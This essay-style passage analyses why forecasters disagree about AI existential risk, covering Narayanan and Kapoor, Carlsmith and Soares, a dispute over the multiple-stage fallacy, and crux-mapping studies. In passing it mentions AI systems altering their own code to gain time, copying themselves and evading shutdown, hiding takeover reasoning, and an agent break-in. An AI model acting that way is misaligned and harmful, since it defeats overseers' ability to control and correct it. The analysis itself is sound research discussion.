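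### What a worldview contains

The best-known use of the word "worldview" in the AI debate is in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, and contrasts this view with treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

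A worldview, as used here, includes opinions, assumptions, a vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods for finding things out and possibly values, all of which reinforce one another. Two people who differ only in their opinions could in principle settle their disagreements one by one, but people with different worldviews may not agree on what the words mean, which facts matter, or whether a question is worth asking.

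Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology view centres on the belief that a long causal chain separates a more capable AI system from any effect on society. They think benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that deployment can go no faster than users, organisations and laws can adapt. In a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan applied this belief to how soon AI will transform society, what work people will do, how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks, and what policymakers should do. Someone who shares the belief has a reason to adjust their answers to all four questions.

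The main rival is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, wrote with his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarises it as a scenario in which AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race.

The two groups have talked many times, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes why these conversations are difficult. The *AI 2027* group asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and sees their lack of an answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor believe human choices could lead to very different futures, so they think such scenarios are meaningful only to someone who already holds the other group's worldview.

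Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar problem with Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who wrote a long response to their essay. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, a crux, and he was surprised that the essay hardly mentions it. Narayanan and Kapoor had said little about it because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the systems and can't be removed by designing better ones.

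In another case, the two sides meant different things by human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools and training as part of human ability, so to them his point about biology did not address their prediction.

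They also disagree about things anyone can measure now. People who think AI is spreading at record speed often mention that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a product is different from changing how one works. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. They say each side has become more certain as evidence has come out.

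### How tightly the beliefs hang together

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who mixes the two worldviews may end up with inconsistent beliefs. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything. If they are right about that, learning that one alarming premise is true should greatly raise someone's credence in the others.

Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also say their economic arguments overlap little with their safety arguments, so a reader can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Their economic case is that better AI won't remove the obstacles to adopting it. Their safety case is mainly that people can control AI systems without first aligning them. A person could believe that businesses will adopt AI slowly and still doubt that anyone can control it.

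Kokotajlo's record also suggests that someone can hold some of these beliefs without the others. In 2021 he published forecasts of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical forecasts "eerily accurate", but say that his forecasts of AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. So someone might reasonably trust Kokotajlo about technical progress and Narayanan and Kapoor about how society responds.

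Even Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with Alexander is less one-sided than it looks. They say recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them, but they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, which makes it at least a partial crux.

Others doubt that the contrast is as deep as the labels suggest. *AI is not normal technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview instead of defending a proposition, but then defend several. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine company heads leaving most big decisions to AI, and calls it odd to describe such systems as normal. If Narayanan does expect AI to be that capable, the two sides disagree less about the technology than about what will happen once people have it.

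### Cruxes and moods

A worldview differs from a single factual crux, though people often describe the same dispute both ways. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, counts three. The two accounts need not conflict, because "Is AI normal?" combines questions about speed, control and institutions. Two people can resolve a factual crux with evidence they both accept, but if they hold different worldviews, they may read the same evidence in opposite ways, as with ChatGPT's users.

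A general mood of optimism is different again. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, Young reports that his estimate of the risk has fallen from 5% to about 1% "vibewise", although he also gives reasons for the change. Someone in a hopeful mood would tend to be hopeful about most things to do with AI, and probably about other dangers too. Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit that description. They expect AI to affect jobs about as much as the more aggressive economists do, and they complain that institutions are slow to change, citing air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

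Their low opinion of institutions even makes them less worried, since slow institutions delay the use of powerful AI. Soares shares that low opinion, but it is a major reason for his alarm, because he expects institutions to fail to stop a dangerous system. Since both sides are similarly pessimistic about institutions, their opposite conclusions about AI are easier to explain by different accounts of how AI causes harm than by mood.

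### From aligned answers to a worldview

The case for inferring a worldview disagreement from people's answers runs as follows:

1. Two people differ in the same direction on most of the premises.
2. The premises are about different subjects.
3. Unrelated disagreements would seldom line up like this, so a common source is probably behind them.
4. That source is a worldview.

If six disagreements were unrelated and each was equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six going the same way would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Six aligned disagreements are weaker evidence of a common source than this suggests, because people usually compare themselves with someone whose total is very different from theirs, and such a large difference forces the answers to line up.

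Carlsmith's 2021 figures show how strong this effect is. Suppose a critic puts the total at 69% instead of Carlsmith's 5%. Raising his three lowest figures to 100% would bring the total to only 49%, so she must give a higher answer than Carlsmith on at least four of the six premises. This holds even if she has an unrelated reason for each answer. To learn something from the pattern, a researcher would have to choose pairs of people without looking at their totals.

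The premises may also cover fewer subjects than they seem to. The main arguments for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking both rely on the idea that Thorstad disputes, so one disagreement about it can look like two.

### Simpler common sources

Even if the answers have a common source, that source could be a single earlier crux. Take-off speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is an obvious candidate. A fast take-off would leave less time to make systems safe and less chance of stopping one that misbehaved. To test this, each person could answer again twice, first supposing that take-off is slow and then that it is fast. If their answers are close both times, take-off speed was probably the crux. If they still disagree about premises that have little to do with speed, such as whether there are strong incentives to build APS systems, something else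 must be involved.

People may also differ in how readily they give extreme probabilities. Soares suspects Carlsmith of favouring middling ones, because Carlsmith's 5% falls between the 12.5% you get by multiplying three 50% chances and the 1.6% you get by multiplying six. Someone who tends to give extreme answers would push high figures higher and low figures lower. So if one person says 40% where the other says 90%, that tendency can't be the whole explanation.

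A researcher could also ask what must go right for humanity to survive. Soares gives an example with three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which puts survival at 22.5%. If she had also put catastrophe at 5% using Carlsmith's premises, her two answers would leave more than 70% unaccounted for. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three requirements were met, which would explain part of the gap. But if most of someone's totals came out low whichever outcome she was estimating, the cause would probably just be that she gives middling numbers to each item.

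Deference could also explain aligned answers, because people in the same community may take several answers from the same few thinkers. The essay *Against Doom and Pause AI* goes further and claims that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument. This is hard to establish from people's beliefs alone. A better test would be to record people's answers before they talk to one another, then see how many of those answers change when a respected member of the community changes one.

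One side may know more of the arguments. If so, the gap should shrink once both sides have read the same material and can explain each other's position well. One reader of Soares's comments on Carlsmith took the arguments seriously but said he could not convincingly argue as someone more than 95% certain of them would. This suggests that some of the gap comes from arguments or intuitions that the pessimists have not conveyed.

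Finally, people may choose a total first and then fit the premises to it, perhaps without noticing. For example, they could lower one figure after seeing that the product looks too high. A researcher could ask about the premises on different days, without mentioning that the answers will be multiplied. Splitting a premise in two should leave the product almost unchanged if people start with the total, but may lower it if they judge each premise separately.

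### When one person changes their mind

If someone's answers depend on a worldview, many of those answers should change when the worldview does. *The Education of a Doomer* (September 2026) seems to be an example. Its author went from excitement about AI to extreme concern, and describes changing their mind about economics, alignment, control and stagnation. But the essay only covers subjects on which the author's views changed, so it can't show how many views stayed the same.

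A blogger who published two estimates offers a slightly better test. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, set out to state all his assumptions. About a year later he published an update, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He still gave 1% each to the claims that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence and that it won't be a physical threat, but he lowered his credence that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%.

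This halving can't explain much of the increase. The chance that intelligence does not bring goodness rose from 70% to 85%. That would multiply a product by 1.2, but his total grew more than sixfold. So if he multiplied such chances to get his total, other answers must have changed much more. The two figures that stayed at 1% are weak evidence against a common source, because they could hardly have fallen further.

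### Soares and Carlsmith

The most detailed exchange between people with very different totals is Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published with Carlsmith's replies. Soares's main estimate, for the three-premise version, is 77%. To check whether he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy, he predicted that his total would be lower with six premises, then quickly estimated the probability of each.

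| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 90% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

His total fell from 77% to 69%. He thinks both are too low, because his later figures would probably rise if he thought about them longer, and because they leave out other routes to catastrophe. The drop suggests that he didn't choose figures to match 77%, although he was expecting a drop when he chose them.

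Soares and Carlsmith differ most on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. Replacing only these two of Carlsmith's figures with Soares's would raise the total from 5% to 27%. Carlsmith gave both premises less than 50%, while Soares gave them 90% and 95%. A habit of giving extreme answers would not explain this difference, because it would push estimates below 50% towards 0%.

Soares expects the period around the first dangerous systems to be chaotic, and this general belief affects both premises. For instance, a team might see its AI planning to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans stop appearing, and carry on. He compares the modern world to *Catch-22*, a novel about wartime absurdity, more than to *Saving Private Ryan*, a film about soldiers who do their duty. He cites the 2016 American elections and the response to COVID-19 as evidence. He calls the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar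 warning, but doubts that it will even bring a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

Carlsmith accepts that he is probably less pessimistic than Soares about the world's competence. He finds the pandemic examples instructive, but he thinks some kinds of incompetence could help, such as excessive fear of new technology. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agrees that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he thinks it is unlikely because he expects few AI systems to be able to do enormous damage without also being able to kill everyone.

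Take-off speed is also part of the disagreement. Soares expects AI's power to rise sharply after a small improvement in how well it thinks, which makes a middle-sized disaster less likely. Carlsmith expects years of work with systems that are dangerous enough to teach researchers something about the real problem. He suggests that Soares give separate estimates for worlds where take-off is slower or where it is harder for one AI system to overpower everyone else, and he expects such questions to be an important source of disagreement. Soares did not give these estimates, but he did say that humanity's odds would be much better if AGI arrived after 2070, so for him timing affects the later premises as well as the first.

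Soares's main guess about the source of the whole disagreement was that Carlsmith sees things from "a different angle altogether", one that seems foreign to Soares. Carlsmith guessed that he is somewhat more hopeful than Soares on many separate questions, including timelines, the ease of alignment, take-off, competence and whether the whole debate is confused, and that these differences add up.

If Carlsmith's explanation is right, no single supposition should remove most of the gap. Readers of the exchange disagreed about which factor was biggest. One thought it was probably how hard it is to make a trained system adopt the goals its developers intended. Another thought it was optimism about choosing the right goals and getting the whole world to cooperate.

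Soares and Carlsmith also have more in common than Narayanan and Alexander do. They mostly use the same vocabulary, accept some of the same evidence, and can suggest predictions or bets that would distinguish their views. But Soares replaces Carlsmith's APS systems with his own category of "scary" systems, and warns that this may explain some of the apparent disagreement. Their disagreement more likely comes from a few general beliefs about competence and speed, along with several smaller differences, than from two separate worldviews.

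### Connections in the world and in people's judgment

Carlsmith considered what could link his premises and suggested a fast take-off, general incompetence, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general." The last concerns Yudkowsky's judgment rather than AI itself. Carlsmith doesn't see why easy alignment should make AGI come sooner or governments respond better. But if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one of these subjects, that would be a reason to trust him on the others.

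He even proposed an argument with only two premises: that AGI arrives by 2070, and that if it does, the people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are right about the risk. Someone using this version would have to say openly how much she trusts them, instead of letting that trust affect six probabilities without her noticing. But she would learn nothing from it about why they might be right.

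Deference and a worldview are easy to confuse because both can link a person's answers on otherwise unconnected subjects. One reader who agreed with Soares said they had written their own response to the report before seeing his, and that their opinions were largely independent. This makes direct copying less likely, but the two could still have absorbed the same ideas over many years.

Carlsmith wants an argument to look exactly as conjunctive as it is. His example of a claim that does require several unlikely things is that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. If one fact connects the stages of an argument, he would make that fact a premise. For Trump's nomination, the premise might be that Trump is a very effective campaigner. The forecaster would then estimate how likely this is, and add the chance that Trump wins the nomination without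 being one.

Soares's point about middle-sized disasters also appealed to Carlsmith, who said he had been thinking of revising his probability for Disempowerment. If few systems can cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to take over, then the probability of Disempowerment given that damage should be higher than his 40%.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

In another dispute, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog was accused of the fallacy after he had already answered the charge. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He put the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Like Cappelen and colleagues, he listed ways humanity might escape, each conditional on the failure of those before it.

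| How humanity escapes | Chance of escape at this stage | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training prevents catastrophic misalignment. | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods solve alignment. | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down. | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity. | 20% | 2.6% |

He considers 2.6% an alarmingly high number. He also gives a separate 8% to catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

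Bentham's Bulldog knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and denies committing it. He points out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thinks Silver's forecast was different because if Trump survived the first three stages, he would probably survive the rest. By contrast, even if AI were misaligned and nobody had received a warning, he would not consider it close to certain that everyone would die.

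Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that calling one's figures conditional does not make them right. He accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes Yudkowsky described, and his most specific objection is about double counting. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed to align the AI, but several of the reasons for optimism at that stage, such as rewarding good behaviour and training in many different environments, are things developers would already have tried. Harms would prefer to merge the two alignment stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which leaves the product of the stages unchanged and would make it easier to see how optimistic the figure is.

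Harms later added a correction, because he had taken the second stage to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and developers use the ratings to train it. Another reader pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant current alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that much of his criticism of the second stage may therefore fail. But his complaint about double counting becomes stronger, because supposing that all current methods have failed rules out more of the reasons for hope at the third stage.

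The last stage has a similar problem. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an AI planning to kill everyone might need experiments that it couldn't carry out in secret. Harms answers that the earlier stages already assume that nobody noticed the danger or managed to shut the AI down, so it may not need secrecy.

Harms's objection to the fourth stage is weaker. He lists five things that must go right: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He then quotes Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that if five steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all five succeed is only about one in three. But these steps are probably connected too. A world that united against a dangerous AI and defeated it would be much more likely to ban it afterwards. Harms makes survival look unlikely by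 using the same kind of multiplication he criticises.

### Are present models aligned?

Harms says the central disagreement with Bentham's Bulldog is whether current AI models are aligned. Bentham's Bulldog thinks models like Anthropic's Claude are aligned, and that the danger is that later ones won't be. Harms thinks no existing model is aligned and that most look friendly only because they are too weak to do much harm.

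This disagreement affects the middle three stages most. Someone who thinks present methods already work has reason to expect that they will keep working and that better ones will fix what remains. Harms thinks present systems already show warning signs, such as an AI research system that altered its own code to get more time. Since these have not led to a ban, he has less reason to expect that the next one will. Bentham's Bulldog is much less optimistic about the first and last stages. He thinks superintelligence is 90% likely and would probably be able to defeat humanity. His optimism is mostly about the stages related to alignment, so a disagreement about alignment explains his figures better than general optimism does.

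Yet the two men don't seem to mean the same thing by "aligned". Bentham's Bulldog mainly asks whether an AI would try to kill or disempower people. Harms wants it to have good values that hold up in unfamiliar situations, even when this means going against what people currently want. They also disagree about what would count as evidence. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a dangerously misaligned model would already have written seriously about takeover in its visible reasoning. Harms doesn't expect present models to do this, because training would not have rewarded such thoughts. He says he would not believe the models were aligned even if everything looked fine.

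This is closer to a worldview disagreement in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but it is not a complete failure to communicate. When Harms wrote to him, Bentham's Bulldog confirmed that a paraphrase of his five stages was accurate. He also conceded that earlier models had been harmless more because they were not very agentic (they did little to pursue goals of their own) than because they were nice. He did not change his position on the last stage, replying that AI might get help from some people and robots without this being enough to destroy the world.

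### What the charge of fallacy comes down to

Harms recommends using only two stages, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether things go well if they do. Regrouping Bentham's Bulldog's existing figures this way hardly changes anything. The risk if someone builds superintelligence is 2.9%, or 3.0% if every future in which a near miss leads to a shutdown counts as one in which people stopped in time. Harms thinks anyone who puts this risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Regrouping would help only if it led Bentham's Bulldog to reconsider the figures.

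Bentham's Bulldog and Harms both accept the chain rule and agree that each probability must be conditional on the failure of the earlier ways to escape. They disagree about how much that condition should change the next probability. Bentham's Bulldog treats the failure of ordinary training as a setback that leaves better methods with a good chance, while Harms treats it as a sign that alignment is hard and that the same methods will probably fail again.

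Two hypothetical forecasters each give ordinary training a 70% chance of working and, when asked separately, give more sophisticated methods the same chance. The first forecaster thinks the approaches would fail for unrelated reasons, so she still gives the more sophisticated methods 70% if ordinary training fails. With Bentham's Bulldog's figures for the remaining stages, her total is 2.6%.

The second gives a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, in which case each approach has a 95% chance of working. If it is hard, each has a 20% chance. When he supposes that ordinary training has failed, his probability that alignment is easy drops from 67% to 11%, and his probability that the more sophisticated methods work drops from 70% to 28%. His total is 6.2%, more than twice hers.

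If he accused her of the multiple-stage fallacy, he would in effect be claiming that the two approaches tend to fail for the same reason. Checking her arithmetic would not show whether he was right. To find out, they would have to discuss why ordinary training might fail and whether the more sophisticated methods have the same weakness.

The charge does not require a worldview disagreement either. These two could agree about governments, take-off speed and when AGI will arrive, and still have very different totals because of one belief about alignment methods. Soares claims more broadly that if the first surprising stages have come true, something is probably making the later ones likely too. The explanation could be that a whole worldview is right, or only that two training methods share a flaw.

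## What correlation means for crux mapping

Crux mapping is a way to find which beliefs explain a large gap between two people's estimates of AI risk. Researchers list the claims on which the two sides differ and measure how much each contributes to the disagreement. Most methods take the claims one at a time, which can mislead if one worldview affects many of a person's answers. But with such a worldview, evidence about one claim can also change the person's mind about others.

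### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed a way for two people to look for cruxes in conversation. The two people make their disagreement precise and then search for a double crux, a claim that is a crux for both. If it is true, one of them will change their mind about the main question, and if it is false, the other will. Suppose two neighbours disagree about closing a shopping street to cars. One favours it because she expects the shops to gain customers, and the other opposes it because he expects them to lose customers. They can stop arguing about cars and look up what happened to shops elsewhere when similar streets were closed.

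This works only if both neighbours would accept the answer. If his view of the shops comes from a general distrust of the council, he may reject the council's figures, or accept them and find another objection. In *Double Crux*, Sabien lists Aumann's agreement theorem among the ideas behind the method. Under this theorem, two people who start with the same probabilities and update correctly can't keep disagreeing about a claim once their credences are common knowledge. People with different worldviews may start with different probabilities, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

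The method may still help such people by giving them something to do other than trying to win. One reader of *Double Crux* suggested that this may be the main benefit, and that the cruxes themselves may not matter much.

### A map of hypotheses

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps cruxes for a whole field instead of for two people. Its diagram and notes cover 15 hypotheses, each worded as a question, including whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether AI's abilities will jump suddenly, and whether present machine learning methods can lead to AGI. Arrows connect the answers to other hypotheses, possible disasters and the kinds of research those answers favour.

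Cottier and Shah describe the arrows in their diagram as "flows of evidence or soft relations", so they don't treat the hypotheses as fully separate. They think the answer about agents strongly affects whether people would notice a catastrophic failure coming. They also point out that correcting AI systems by trial and error assumes there will be no sudden jump. Some beliefs therefore affect the answers to several later questions. But the diagram contains no probabilities, so readers can't use it to tell how large these effects are.

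The diagram also leaves out most social questions. One commenter gave the example of whether AI researchers will be careful and competent by default. Soares and Carlsmith's exchange suggests that beliefs about competence affect several premises at once, so two readers could disagree about much of the diagram because of a belief it omits.

### Putting a number on a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how important each crux is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She will raise her risk estimate to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't.

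The value of information is the average size of her update, weighted by how likely each answer is. With U for the catastrophe and C for the possible crux, it is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old probability p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's crux is worth 35% × 0.0080 + 65% × 0.0027 = 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux gives her about 2% of the most she could learn. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%.

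They also measure the value of discrimination, which is positive if learning the answer would, on average, bring two people's risk estimates closer together, and negative if it would push them further apart.

### Crediting one premise at a time

Using such measures to list the share of a disagreement that each premise explains assumes that people can settle each premise separately and that each premise's share is fixed. The second assumption can fail badly, as a simple case shows.

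Anna, a pessimist, gave each of six premises 90%, and Tom, an optimist, gave each 30%. Multiplying these gives her a total of 53%, which is 729 times his 0.07%. If either of them adopts the other's figure for one premise, the ratio falls by a factor of three. Since 3⁶ = 729, each premise accounts for a sixth of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

In percentage points, the shares are very different. If the pessimist adopts the optimist's figure for one premise, her total falls to 18%, which closes 67% of the gap. If the optimist adopts her figure for the same premise, his total rises only to 0.2%, which closes 0.3% of the gap. The table shows what happens if they then change the other figures one by one.

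| Premises changed so far | Pessimist's total | Share of the original gap closed by this change | Optimist's total | Share of the original gap closed by this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 67% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 22% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 7% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 2% | 5.9% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 17.7% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 0.3% | 53.1% | 67% |

A researcher who tested each premise separately on the pessimist would find that each explains 67% of the gap, which adds up to about 400% for all six. Testing them separately on the optimist would give a total of less than 2%. Averaging over every order in which the premises could be changed would give each one a sixth of the gap, but only because this example treats all six alike.

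These problems come from multiplying, and would arise even if the six disagreements were unrelated. Correlation adds another problem, because how much a premise matters to the disagreement depends on why the pessimist changes her mind about it. Suppose she lowers her figure for one premise from 90% to 30%. If she found a flaw in one specific argument, she can leave the other five figures alone. If she lost confidence in her whole worldview, she should lower the other five too, and might end up close to the optimist's total.

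### An experiment with 22 forecasters

Rosenberg and colleagues tested crux mapping in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptical group had 11 members, nine of them superforecasters, and the concerned group had 11 researchers who expected a much higher risk. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the project.

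The participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned 33 of these into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question. The researchers then asked them to spend about an hour on each of four questions. Nearly all the questions concerned events by 2030.

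The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's, because permanently losing power to AI would not count on its own.

| Group | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end | Range at the end |
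|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the debate. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of agreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. One concerned participant summarised this as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and gave "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for her own side. Each group could apparently see the other's list of requirements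 and still think its own was the right one.

Adversarial collaborations also commonly end without a winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that the most common result, among scholars who had completed one, was a deeper understanding of the problem. Scholars who gave up before finishing might report less encouraging results.

### The strongest cruxes

The next table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not be consistent with each other in the way one person's answers would be.

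| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptical: chance of the event | Sceptical: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
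| Major powers officially declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in principle | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

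The question that did most to bring the groups together was about the findings of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and whose evaluation work was then called ARC Evals. This question was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, while the next best was the top choice for only seven.

The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would. Both groups therefore put a lot of weight on the judgment of people like themselves. The median sceptic would not update at all if alignment researchers became less worried.

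Six questions had no value of information for the median member of either group, including those on required testing, faster American economic growth, and whether concern about AI would become a partisan issue. The wording may explain some of these results. For example, both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would tend to seek power, but they gave no weight to a question about published demonstrations of power-seeking, which several participants considered too easy to produce.

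### How much of the gap the best question closes

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the METR question with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Blake will move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap to 30.3 points. If it doesn't, Yael will drop to 19.4% and Blake will hardly move, which narrows the gap to 19.2 points.

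Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22% and report that the expected gap falls by 5.35%, to 21.48 points. But weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of only 4.6%. The difference seems to arise because they calculated the 5.35% on their logarithmic scale and then applied it to a gap in percentage points. The choice of scale makes little difference here, but it can matter much more, as it does for the pessimist and the optimist.

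The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation uses a lower probability for the finding than Yael does. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by her own 31.5%, average out to her present 22.9%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent, so she can't expect, on average, to become less worried. If Blake and Yael had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would have stayed the same. In general, a question can't be expected to bring two people closer together if they agree on how likely each answer is, however much they would update.

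The answers to some questions would move people's estimates further apart. Riley, a participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, would not change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so the most likely result was a wider gap.

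Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why even the best question would help so little. Events before 2030 may not reveal much about 2100, and there may be better questions that nobody thought of. The sceptics' initial forecasts were also so low that they could not consistently expect large increases.

Another of their explanations is that people's worldviews shape what they imagine when they suppose, for example, that an AI will resist being shut down. A concerned participant may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a trivial case that only technically counts. One sceptic said that METR might find the three abilities in a "very weak" form. So two people who answer the same conditional question may be supposing quite different things.

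### Evidence of a worldview disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the dispute was often connected to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Its members were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations.

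The long-term forecasts fit a disagreement about the pace of change quite well. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at most economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (the median forecasts were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being. But the concerned group expected most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

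Other answers divide less neatly between the two groups. The participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Across both groups, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took the growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. If each group had a single worldview, its members would probably have agreed more about what such an important event meant.

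The researchers also chose people who disagreed strongly, so the two groups likely differ more sharply than people in general do. Each group's trust in its own peers could reflect deference as well as a worldview.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions run until 2030, so we can't fully test them for more than four years. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on the METR question but doesn't settle it. METR or a similar group would have to conclude that the best models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test. A break-in alone doesn't show that they can do all three.

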